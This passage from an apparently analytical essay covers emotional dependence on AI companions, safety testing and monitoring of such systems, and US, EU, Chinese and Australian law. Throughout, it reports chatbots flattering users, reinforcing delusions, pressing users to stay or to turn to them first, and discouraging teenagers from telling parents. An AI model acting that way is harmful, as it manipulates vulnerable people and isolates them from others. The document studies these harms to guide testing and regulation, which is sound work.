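Lange accepts that these principles only mitigate the problem. He sees even reversing an unpopular update as a further use of the same power. Replika's users got their companions back in March 2023 only because Luka decided to return them. The principles also do little for people who feel guilty about leaving. Continuity assurance might even make the guilt worse, because a companion that will always be there is harder to leave.

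Independent review could reduce safety if it delayed an urgent fix. A provider can avoid this by letting the reviewers examine emergency changes after they are released.

### When a well-loved model encourages delusions

Suppose Morning Call discovers that Peggy has been agreeing with subscribers who believe their neighbours are spying on them. The company has a safer model, but it sounds different, and most of the 100,000 subscribers love Peggy as it is. When an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT too flattering, OpenAI could go back to the previous version. Morning Call can't fix Peggy that way, because the fault is in the version people are attached to.

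The company could switch models today or give four weeks' notice. The cost of waiting is roughly:

extra people harmed = subscribers × weekly risk of a serious delusion due to the model × weeks of delay

If the weekly risk is 1 in 50,000, waiting four weeks would harm about 100,000 × (1 ÷ 50,000) × 4 = 8 people. Waiting would be better only if it prevented more than eight equally serious crises among grieving subscribers, or one for every 12,500 subscribers. Both rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The Reddit studies don't show how often grieving subscribers have such crises, because they count posts rather than people in crisis.

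Still, immediate withdrawal seems right, because the company can help grieving subscribers after the switch but can't undo what someone does under a delusion during the notice period. A deluded subscriber may also hurt a neighbour who never agreed to the risk. The company also shouldn't keep the old model for those who pay or protest, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025. Subscribers campaigning to keep a model they knew to be dangerous would be an example of the empathic shutdown problem.

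The company has to withdraw only the dangerous model immediately. It can keep Peggy's name, voice and memory of ordinary facts, leave old conversations available to read, and have staff phone the most attached subscribers that week. A gradual withdrawal would make more sense if the fault were milder, such as praising bad poetry, or if separate software could reliably block the dangerous replies in the meantime.

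An immediate switch has its own danger for people who are already deluded, because they may work it into the delusion. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote users who believed that their companions were possessed or "trapped behind the Safety Layer". A subscriber who thinks this may try to rescue Peggy. A member of staff, not Peggy, should tell the subscriber plainly that the company replaced the old version because it sometimes agreed with things that weren't true, and that the company won't bring it back. If the subscriber asks to export her old conversations, staff should warn her that loading them into another chatbot could start the same trouble again.

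## Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

If Morning Call had found Peggy's fault before anyone became attached, it would not have to choose between causing subscribers grief and leaving them deluded. A provider can look for such faults before release in simulated conversations, which are quick and put nobody at risk. It can then test a new version with volunteers for several weeks to see how it affects them. After release, it can monitor how people use the system, which may reveal problems that are too rare or develop too slowly to appear in a trial.

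### Simulated conversations

The simplest tests send a model single messages. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses 368 of them, covering 31 behaviours seen in people who bond with AI. Each reply is classed as encouraging companionship, keeping a boundary or neutral. All four models tested encouraged companionship more often than they kept boundaries. But a single message can't show whether a model gives way to a user who persists.

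Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026), in *CoMPASS*, tested this in 800 conversations with eight models that were free to use in April 2026. Claude Sonnet 4 played the users, four invented adults such as Ray, a recently widowed retiree who opens with small talk. Over up to 12 exchanges, the simulated user increasingly treated the model being tested as a person, expressed affection for it or handed it decisions. Some conversations combined all three kinds of pressure, and control conversations had none.

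Two language models then graded every reply from 0 to 3 on seven behaviours, including returning affection and accepting a role as a substitute for other people. A reply scored 0 if it kept a boundary, 1 if it was neutral, and 2 or 3 if it encouraged the bond. Both models gave a 3 to one Grok reply that told the user to "come to me first".

According to the main judge, combined pressure significantly raised the overall scores of six of the eight models. The other two were Claude models. Average scores across all conversations ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older version of Grok. Large and small models from the same company scored similarly, so training choices probably matter more than size.

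The main judge was a Claude model, which raises the suspicion of favouritism. The other judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models in almost the same order, so favouritism probably doesn't explain the ranking. But Claude gave 52% of replies a score of 0, while GPT-5.2 gave only 9% that score, and the two judges disagreed on 10 of the 24 main comparisons. A provider can use such a test to compare a new version of its model with the old one, but it shouldn't treat any score as proof of safety.

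A model might also score well by giving everyone curt replies. *CompanionBench* (2026) grades how well a model handles a relationship, and criticises tests that treat more warmth as always better. It reports that safety tests such as INTIMA measure something different, so a provider needs both kinds of test.

Slow deterioration seems to be hardest for models to detect. The company Mpathic had 50 clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or developed gradually. Common Sense Media (2025) likewise found that good single replies to teenagers hid failures that appeared over several turns. A test script for emotional dependence should therefore start with small signs. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026),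 for example, the simulated user says early on, "my friend called but i didn't feel like picking up".

### How to read a provider's scores

OpenAI publishes results from its own simulated conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that 96.1% of the August model's replies complied with the company's policy on emotional reliance, compared with 98.9% for its predecessor. OpenAI considered the two results comparable. Both sound nearly perfect, but a long conversation contains many replies. If failures were independent, the chance of at least one in 30 replies would be:

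chance of a failure = 1 − 0.961³⁰ ≈ 70%

For the older model it would be about 28%. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, and OpenAI chooses difficult cases, so ordinary users would see far fewer. Still, providers should also publish the share of conversations that contain a failure.

The same tests showed a significant fall in the self-harm score, from 96.7% to 90.1%. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users, so it released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy. OpenAI has explained that simulated tests are close to a "worst case". Measurements from live use show how common a problem is. Good results from live use don't cancel out a bad result in a simulation, because the worst cases may be too rare to show up in a short experiment.

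Even experts disagree about what a good reply is. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. When a provider reports 97% compliance, that figure measures how well its model follows the provider's own definition of a good reply.

Manipulation is easier to define, but ruling it out takes many tests. In De Freitas and colleagues' audit of farewells, the wellness app Flourish produced no manipulative replies in 200 conversations. When a test finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3 divided by the number of conversations, or 1.5% here. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, a provider needs about 3,000 conversations with no failures. A test of that size is practical when software plays the user.

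### Trials for release decisions

A simulated user can't become lonely or stop seeing friends, so a provider also needs to run a trial with people. The provider should randomly assign participants to the new version, the current version or a waiting list.

Four weeks is a sensible minimum for a trial. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, liking for warm models faded over the month, while separation distress rose mostly in the last week. The provider should measure both, along with loneliness, time spent with other people and whom participants would rather turn to for support. It should also ask whom they last confided in.

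The number of participants needed depends on how small an effect the provider wants to detect. For an effect of d standard deviations:

participants per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a trial needs about 1,570 people in each group. The provider should decide in advance the largest harm it would accept, and release the new version only if the trial's confidence interval rules out anything worse. Without this rule, it could test 50 people, too few to reliably detect a small effect, find no significant harm and declare the product safe.

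Satisfaction scores are easy to collect, but they can be high even when a companion is doing harm. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations. The analysis found rare cases where the AI undermined people's ability to make their own decisions, and those people initially rated the conversations positively.

People may also be satisfied with the AI but still lonely. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 people who use AI socially into five groups, according to how close and how practical their relationship with it was. People in the closer groups felt much more cared for and connected in the relationship, but their loneliness differed only slightly from the other groups'. A provider that asked only about the relationship could therefore get a flattering result. Because this was a single survey, it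 can't show what the relationships caused.

### Detecting reliance after release

A trial with a few thousand people will miss rare harms, and it can't cover updates that don't exist yet. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) lists factors that could change how people respond to a chatbot, including the model version, unannounced updates, the amount and duration of use, and critical incidents. A provider should record all of these so that, if users' distress rises, it can check whether an update came first.

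Usage records can show that someone has started talking to an AI companion at four every morning, but not why. A new mother who is awake with her baby and a man who can't stop using the companion might have identical records. To tell them apart, the provider has to ask them or analyse what they say.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy for analysing conversations. It separates 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance, such as letting the AI judge whether one's feelings are justified, from 35 harms, such as distress or loss of autonomy. Five researchers applied it to 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, leaving out histories that were purely roleplay.

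At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories, and a harm linked to the AI appeared in 10.5%. The two most common behaviours were sharing details of one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion. People can do both without any problem, so the 63.2% figure doesn't mean that most users were dependent. Five histories contained 61% of the messages that showed any of the behaviours, so serious reliance may be concentrated in a few people. MIT Media Lab similarly reports that, among heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, only a small group used it in a highly emotional way.

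Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether three open language models could find the behaviours automatically. At least one set-up met their standard for 12 of the 14 behaviours. The models never detected the other two: returning compulsively and saying that one doesn't need to talk to other people. These are among the most worrying signs, but the data contained only six examples of them.

The successful results also overstate how well the detectors would work in real use. Nguyen and colleagues tested them on sets in which one message in five showed the behaviour, and warned that it is far rarer in real conversations. Emotional dependence on the AI appeared in about 1.4% of users' messages. If about 78% of the messages flagged by the best detector for it were correct in the test, as its score roughly implies, only 17% might be correct at the real rate. The detector could do somewhat better,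 because the test included an unusual number of misleading examples.

### What providers report

The best-known estimate of emotional reliance comes from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of "heightened levels of emotional attachment". OpenAI defines the concerning pattern as exclusive attachment at the expense of real-world relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Platformer calculated that 0.15% was 1.2 million people at the time. At the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in February 2026, the same share would be 1.35 million. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a newer estimate.

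Other figures measure how people use AI, not how much they rely on it. *People use AI for companionship much less than we're led to think* (Iyer, 2025) reports Anthropic's count of "affective" conversations, which are personal exchanges driven by emotional or psychological needs, such as coaching or companionship. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers a broader category. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report on a document that an OpenAI employee shared with the newspaper.

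| What the company counted | Share | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users with possible signs of heightened attachment | 0.15% of weekly users | October 2025 |
| Affective conversations with Claude | 2.9% of conversations | June 2025 |
| Companionship and roleplay with Claude | Under 0.5% of conversations | June 2025 |
| Requests to Claude for personal guidance | About 6% of conversations | April 2026 |
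| Requests to ChatGPT for life advice | About 15% of conversations | November 2026 |

Comparing the rows wouldn't show which company has more dependent users. Anthropic's study of affective conversations also left out extreme usage, where dependence would be easiest to find.

The 0.15% estimate could be too high or too low. OpenAI's software may flag people who are only being affectionate, and it will miss those who never mention their attachment. OpenAI acknowledged that small differences in measurement can change such figures a lot, but gave no error rates. Readers need those rates to judge the estimate because, for something this rare, they matter more than the figure itself.

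### When most flags are wrong

Suppose 0.15% of users are dependent. A classifier has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of dependent users, and 99% specificity, meaning that it correctly leaves 99% of the others alone. Among a million users:

- 1,500 are dependent, and the classifier flags 1,350 of them
- 998,500 are not dependent, and the classifier flags 9,985 of them

share of flagged users who are dependent = 1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

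The classifier flags 11,335 people, and nearly nine in ten of them aren't dependent. Its specificity would have to be about 99.86% for half of the flags to be right.

The number of flags is also a poor warning signal. If dependence doubled to 0.3% of users, the total would rise by only 12%, from 11,335 to 12,670, because most flags are false either way. To follow the trend, a provider should ask trained staff to check a random sample of conversations from users who have agreed to this.

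The same classifier would be much more useful on a companion app where a larger share of users were dependent. If 5% of Morning Call's 100,000 subscribers were dependent, it would flag 5,450 people, of whom 4,500, or 83%, would be dependent. Requiring flags in two separate weeks would also help. In the original example, 92% of the remaining flags would be right if the errors were independent. In practice they won't be, since a person who writes effusively will do so every week.

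Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive interventions need stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone shouldn't justify a drastic one. A single automated flag can justify a response that would be harmless if the flag were wrong. For example, if Joan keeps asking her AI companion, Peggy, whether she was right to be cross with her sister, Peggy could ask what Joan thinks before giving a view. Repeated flags might justify a call from a member of staff, but not locking Joan out or telling her family. Nobody seems to have tested whether these gentler responses reduce dependence.

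### The privacy cost

To detect dependence, a provider has to analyse people's most intimate conversations, including what they say about relatives who never agreed to the analysis. A score for emotional dependence would also be useful to anyone trying to sell those people something. Nguyen and colleagues warn that providers could use such signals to increase engagement.

Scoring every adult user of a general-purpose assistant for dependence by default seems hard to justify when nearly nine in ten flags are wrong and the best response is a gentle question that the assistant could ask anyone. The provider can use a random sample with names removed to estimate how common dependence is. Anthropic's study of personal guidance used a privacy-preserving tool on a million conversations. A companion app has a better case for monitoring individuals, because more of its flags would be right, but it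 should still ask users first. It should also delete flags after a few weeks and keep them away from staff who work on advertising or growth.

Monitoring for signs of suicide risk is different because a missed case can be fatal. OpenAI has so far limited the safety notes that ChatGPT carries between conversations to self-harm and harm to others, which seems a reasonable limit.

### Independent audits of social effects

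A provider can study its users, but it has little reason to look for harm to those users' friends. Shi and colleagues want regulators to require major platforms to commission and publish independent audits. These would examine whether, across the population, heavy use of AI for emotional support is associated with less human interaction, more loneliness or less investment in relationships.

An audit that found a correlation between AI use and loneliness would be weak evidence that AI makes people lonelier, because lonely people turn to AI more. National loneliness surveys would struggle to detect the effect. If 4% of adults use AI for companionship and each becomes lonelier by 0.1 standard deviations, the national average rises by only 0.004 standard deviations. By the formula for trial sizes, detecting this would take nearly a million people in each of two surveys.

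Auditors would do better to compare people or places that a provider has treated differently. Providers often release features gradually. If a provider released a new companion feature in randomly chosen towns first, auditors could survey users and non-users there and in the towns still waiting. Including non-users would show whether their friends had become less available. The auditors would need to know when each town got the feature, which model version it ran on and how much people used it. They wouldn't need to read conversations, and they could ask survey participants for permission to link their answers to their usage records.

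OpenAI already publishes aggregate data on who uses ChatGPT, which monitoring could build on. But the data exclude under-18s, and figures on age or language can't show whether users see less of their friends.

Universities could run the audits, and national statistics offices already have experience measuring how people spend their time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has relevant experience because several of its researchers worked on Kirk's trial. Charities such as Common Sense Media can test a product without the company's help, but they can't see how people use it. Complete independence will be hard to find. For example, one of the senior researchers behind the taxonomy of overreliance sits on OpenAI's expert council on wellbeing. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor, charging the provider for the audit and requiring publication whatever the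 result.

### Deciding in advance what would stop the service

These measurements protect no one if the provider can explain away a bad result. Morning Call should publish its limits before launch and let someone whose pay doesn't depend on subscriptions enforce them. The limits below are examples, and a provider with different users would need to choose its own.

| Result | What Morning Call does |
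|---|---|
| In 3,000 simulated goodbyes, Peggy presses anyone to stay | Fixes the fault and repeats the test before release |
| A four-week trial can't rule out a fall of 0.1 standard deviations in time spent with other people | Holds back the new version and changes it or runs a larger trial |
| Separation distress rises by 0.1 standard deviations and loneliness doesn't improve | Removes any claims of feeling or personal history, then repeats the trial |
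| Confirmed cases of dependence in the random sample double after an update | Returns to the previous version, if that version is safe, while it investigates |
| After six months, subscribers who had few visitors see less of other people than similar people on the waiting list | Stops enrolling people and, if a second survey agrees, plans to close the service |
| Staff confirm that Peggy has repeatedly encouraged delusions or self-harm | Withdraws that version the same day |

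## Meeting the law and judging whether it is enough

Morning Call can publish limits on what Peggy may do, then quietly drop them when they start to cost money. A legal duty is harder to drop, and it also binds companies that would never have set limits themselves. Most laws on AI companions so far come from US states, and they protect children much more than adults.

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve state laws on companion bots as of the start of September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. The other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027. New York and California have since passed stricter second laws.

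| Law | Whom it protects | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| New York's first law | Users of all ages | 5 November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | All users, with extra rules for known minors | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's S9051B | Minors, and adults who haven't passed an age check | 1 January 2027 |
| California's SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | Minors | Mostly 1 July 2027, with first audits due by 1 January 2029 |

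These laws may also apply to general-purpose assistants, not only to apps like Replika. SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a person's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots that people use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. People use ChatGPT for much more than that, so SB 243 almost certainly covers it. New York's first law is narrower. It applies only to systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters, so a provider might avoid it by removing the unprompted questions.

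### Disclosure

All twelve laws require providers to disclose that a chatbot is an AI, but they differ on who must be told and how often. In California, providers must tell adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human. They must always tell users they know are minors, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. According to the New York State Senate's summary, New York's first law requires providers to remind every user that the chatbot is an AI at least once a day, and in chats that last more than three hours. Washington's law also requires providers to prevent their chatbots from claiming to be human, whatever the user's age.

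These duties are cheap to meet and they prevent outright deception. They probably do little about attachment, and the reminders remain untested.

### Crisis protocols

The twelve laws also require a protocol for detecting suicidal users and referring them to help. Under SB 243, a provider can't offer a companion chatbot to anyone, adult or child, without one. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require an escalation procedure for people who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. In Oregon, providers must follow clinical best practice when someone keeps talking about suicide after seeing a helpline number. This is probably the most useful crisis rule, because by OpenAI's account ChatGPT pointed Adam Raine towards help more than 100 times before he died by suicide.

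From 1 July 2027, Californian providers must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The number will be hard to interpret. A rise could mean that more users are in distress or that the software has become better at noticing them. A high number could also be mistaken for success, even if it included a hundred referrals that one boy ignored.

Adam's Law, whose text CalMatters (2026) reproduces, adds duties towards children. When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, a provider must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, so a helpline button would be enough. Telling a parent is compulsory, where practicable, only if the provider knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed as a result of the conversations. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026)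 therefore overstates the law when it reports that providers will have to alert parents to a threat of self-harm. The law sensibly excuses a provider from notifying a parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger.

### Limits for minors

Ten of the twelve laws, all but New York's first and Rhode Island's, have extra rules for minors. Most apply when the provider knows, or has reason to know, that a user is under 18. Adam's Law puts more of the burden on the provider. A company must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

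For children, Adam's Law sets four defaults:

- The chatbot doesn't carry memories from one conversation to the next, although older teenagers can return to stored chats.
- It sends no push notifications.
- One session lasts at most an hour.
- Total use of the company's chatbots is at most two hours a day.

Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. A 17-year-old whose parents won't link an account can't change them, though he can move to another company's chatbot when his two hours are up. Nobody has tested these time limits in a trial. The rule also has no exception for a child who reaches a limit during a crisis, so a provider's crisis procedure should connect the child to a person before the session closes.

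The exception to the ban on memory is better drafted, because it lets a chatbot keep information needed for the child's safety. For example, the chatbot can remember that a teenager talked about suicide on Monday, even if it forgets her favourite band.

### Bans on manipulation

New York's S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, has the broadest scope. Its text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), applies to any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation in ordinary language, with exemptions for narrow business and technical tools. It bans twelve features for minors. The table compares them with the closest rules in Adam's Law.

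| New York bans | Nearest rule in California |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions | No claims to be human, conscious or capable of emotion |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or a position of authority | No simulated romance or claims of special understanding |
| Personal opinions and emotional appeals | No asking for money to keep the relationship going |
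| Flattery or sycophancy | No excessive praise out of proportion to the context |
| Unprompted questions about the user's emotions | None |
| Using personal or health information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago | Memory off by default, except for safety and some settings |
| Deceiving minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature | Periodic notices that it is an AI |
| Any other simulated companionship the attorney general adds | None |
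| Promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse | Similar |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help | No discouraging the child from telling an adult, or helping to hide use |
| Putting engagement ahead of safety | No discouraging breaks or urging frequent return |
| Sexually explicit material | Similar |

Some of these rules respond to things chatbots have reportedly said, such as ChatGPT's alleged claim to know Adam Raine better than his brother did. The rules on flattery and simulated feeling also have some support from trials.

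The two states differ most in how strictly they hold companies to the rules. California requires "reasonable measures" to prevent the listed behaviour, so a company that trains and tests its model properly shouldn't be liable for one gushing reply. New York makes it unlawful to provide the feature at all, and the text of its law has no similar allowance for a company that tried to comply.

New York's rule on old information may also make children less safe. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she wants to die, and on Tuesday asks how many tablets are in a packet. A note from Monday would show why the second question is dangerous, but it contains information about her mental health from an earlier session, and the ban has no exception for safety. The attorney general can issue regulations under the law and should use them to clarify this before a provider deletes its safety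 notes to comply.

Connecticut instead forbids a company to offer minors an AI companion if the company could reasonably foresee that it "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Read literally, this rule is very strict, because a persistent user can get most language models to produce almost anything. Several of the twelve laws also forbid chatbots to pose as mental health professionals, and at least eight other state laws deal only with AI for mental health.

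### Risk assessments and audits

From 1 July 2027, Adam's Law requires a provider to assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot in California, and to reduce the risks it finds. The provider must describe how it tested for each kind of harm and name any outside experts it consulted. If it relied only on public benchmarks, it must explain why.

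Existing products must then have an independent audit by 1 January 2029 and every two years after that. A riskier new version needs an audit before its release. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The attorney general receives a summary of the audit, and the public receives a shorter one.

These are the most demanding testing rules in any of the US laws, but a company could pass every audit even if its teenage users gradually stopped seeing their friends. The provider chooses and pays its auditor, who checks whether the provider has set up policies and followed them, not whether children are better off. The law also counts psychological harm only if it is severe and reasonably foreseeable.

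### Liability

SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Under S9051B, only New York's attorney general can sue. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can also make a company hand over profits, compensate people, and destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law doesn't define what counts as one violation. Forty flattering messages to one teenager could bring a penalty of up to $1 million if a court counted each message, but only up to $25,000 if it counted each teenager. An order to destroy a model trained on children's chats could cost a company far more than either penalty.

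States have also sued under older laws, which apply whether or not a legislature has ever mentioned chatbots. They rely on four main theories:

- **Deceptive practices.** The company misled consumers, for example about how safe its product was. The state doesn't have to prove that the chatbot caused a particular death.
- **Public nuisance.** The company endangered the health of the public in general.
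- **Product liability.** The product's design was defective. Under strict liability, the claimant doesn't have to prove that the company was careless.
- **Negligence.** The company failed to take reasonable care to prevent a foreseeable harm.

Kentucky's 2026 suit against Character.AI was the first state action against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June (*Complaint*, 2026). Top Class Actions (2026) reports that the complaint draws on all four theories and alleges gross negligence, a more extreme kind of carelessness. On 12 June, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, 2026).

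On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, says the suits combine consumer protection and public nuisance claims. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, and that after winning people's trust, ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling their parents things. The states want penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works. They also want limits on OpenAI's development of self-improving AI, which has little to do with companionship.

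OpenAI replied that ChatGPT has protections for young people that many rival products lack. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may predate the version for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August. The states answer that it is far from clear the new version is any safer, and Common Sense Media has found that some of its protections don't work as intended.

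Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are among the twelve states with companion chatbot laws, but all three sued before those laws took effect. A provider therefore faces legal risks beyond the chatbot laws. It should also be careful about what it promises. Adam's Law requires companies to publish a child safety policy, and a company that doesn't follow its own policy gives prosecutors strong grounds for a deception case.

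### Congress, Europe, China and Australia

Congress has so far left most regulation of AI companions to the states. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require age verification for chatbot users. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into seven companies' chatbots in September 2025. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Congress is doing little to regulate AI and that President Trump has warned states not to regulate it themselves.

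The European Union's AI Act protects adults as well as children. From 2 August 2026, Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Article 5, in force since February 2025, bans manipulative techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation with the same effects. Fines for breaking these bans can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The bans could apply to a companion that pressures lonely people into spending money, but ordinary warmth that makes someone attached probably falls well short of what they prohibit. The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law aimed at manipulative and addictive design.

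Italy acted earlier, through data protection law. In 2023 its regulator ordered Luka, the company that owns Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, and in 2025 it fined the company €5 million. It found that Luka had lacked a valid legal basis for using people's data and had no age verification at the time of the 2023 order. Privacy law applies to any provider that stores intimate conversations, but it offers little protection against a companion that makes its users miserable while handling their data properly.

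China's rules on human-like interactive services, in force since 15 July 2026, deal most directly with the relationship between user and AI. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 prohibited providers from designing services to replace social contact or induce dependence. It also required them to assess users' emotions and dependence, intervene if someone seemed addicted, remind people to take a break after two hours' continuous use, and have a human take over if a user talked of suicide. These requirements address the harm more directly than a notice that the user is talking to an AI, but they also oblige companies to monitor people's feelings in a country where the state can demand the records.

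Australia regulates AI companions mainly by their content. Its online safety regulator, eSafety, registered industry codes in September 2025 that have applied to AI companion chatbots since March 2026. The codes require age assurance to keep children from seeing sexual material or content that encourages self-harm.

### One adult and a general-purpose assistant

Suppose Martin, a 50-year-old accountant, starts using ChatGPT for spreadsheets in January. In March he asks it to help him word an email to his brother about their father's care. By December he confides in it for twenty minutes most nights, and he hardly ever rings his brother. He knows that ChatGPT is an AI, and he has never mentioned suicide.

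| If Martin lives in | What the law does for him |
|---|---|
| California | Requires a crisis protocol, which he never triggers. He gets no AI notice, because he isn't misled |
| New York | Requires a daily reminder, if ChatGPT meets the first law's definition. From January 2027, S9051B adds an age check |
| The EU | Bans manipulation that is likely to cause him significant harm |
| China | Under the draft rules, requires the provider to look for signs of dependence |
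| Australia | Nothing under the companion codes, which protect children |

New York's law has an odd result. From January 2027, ChatGPT can't flatter Martin or use what he said last night about his father until he passes an age check. After that it can do both, with no limit on the flattery. He might well want the memory without the flattery, but the law gives him no right to have one without the other.

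The laws give Martin some protection. If he became suicidal, a crisis protocol might save his life, and if OpenAI lied to him about ChatGPT, his state could sue. But most of these places don't require anyone to find out whether he and people like him are losing touch with their brothers.

### Following change over months

Shi and colleagues' work on people who drift into emotional dependence supports an argument for a different kind of law:

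1. People often begin with a practical task on a general-purpose assistant and start to confide in it later.
2. Each conversation is short and looks harmless, so it breaks no rule about deception, crises or long sessions.
3. Any harm comes from the accumulated change, as a person turns to AI sooner and to other people less.
4. A law that looks at single sessions, or only at products sold as companions, will therefore miss the harm.
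5. So the law should also require providers to find out how their users change over months.

Martin's twenty minutes a night would add up to about 120 hours a year, though no session would come near three hours. The first two steps are fairly secure, but the third is less so, and a law that assumed strong path dependence would go beyond what the research supports.

That uncertainty is a reason for legislatures to require measurements before they impose restrictions. When large providers launch a new memory or voice feature, a legislature could make them compare randomly chosen groups of adult users with and without it, and publish the effects on loneliness and time spent with other people. The results would show whether stricter rules were justified. Small companies could be exempt, because such trials need thousands of participants.

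The duty should apply to groups of users, not individuals. A law that required OpenAI to notice Martin's growing reliance would make it score every adult user's private conversations, and most of the alarms would be false. The AI Act already leaves some room for a cumulative approach, since one of its recitals (passages that help courts interpret the law) recognises harms that are "accumulated over time". But the harm must still be significant and come from manipulation or exploitation, and a slow loss of contact with a brother may involve neither of these.

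### Objections

Critics of these laws complain first that the wording is vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, whom Levy quotes, says that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." For example, if a 14-year-old finishes a hard algebra problem and the chatbot replies "Brilliant, you stuck with it", a prosecutor might call the reply flattery, though a teacher would call it encouragement. California's test of disproportionate praise is better but still requires judgment. Regulators could publish worked examples, as tax authorities do, and ask clinicians and teachers to help write them. People will still disagree about some cases, as OpenAI's clinicians did.

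The main legal threat to the stricter US laws is a free speech challenge. Kandi Parsons, a lawyer quoted in *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children’s Online Safety Bills Into Law* (Hutchinson, 2026), expects challenges if more restrictive laws come close to affecting First Amendment rights. American courts generally give governments more room to require a plain factual notice from a business than to ban speech because of its content. A required notice such as "You are talking to an AI" should therefore be fairly safe, while New York's ban on a chatbot's "personal opinions" looks vulnerable to a challenge. Companies will argue that the ban also affects the child's right to hear those opinions. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's replies count as protected speech. New York's law is drafted so that if a court strikes down one of its twelve bans, the others survive.

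Differences between state laws are expensive for providers, who have to track different definitions, ages and notices. They can usually follow the strictest rule everywhere, but this is a poor solution when that rule is worse for users, as New York's rule on earlier sessions may be. The cost is hardest on small companies, while a large one may welcome regulation. OpenAI supported Adam's Law, and Parsons suggests that big companies like common requirements because their competitors then can't avoid the expense. A federal law would reduce the differences between states, but a weak one that overrode state laws would leave children with less protection than they have now.

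The objection that matters most for users is that strict laws will deprive them of useful tools. The Business Council of New York State argued in a May memo that S9051B would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The bill doesn't ban minors from anything, but a company facing $25,000 penalties for an undefined offence may stop serving teenagers to avoid the risk. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had a similar worry in 2025 when he vetoed AB 1064 over its "broad restrictions" on conversational AI, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature.

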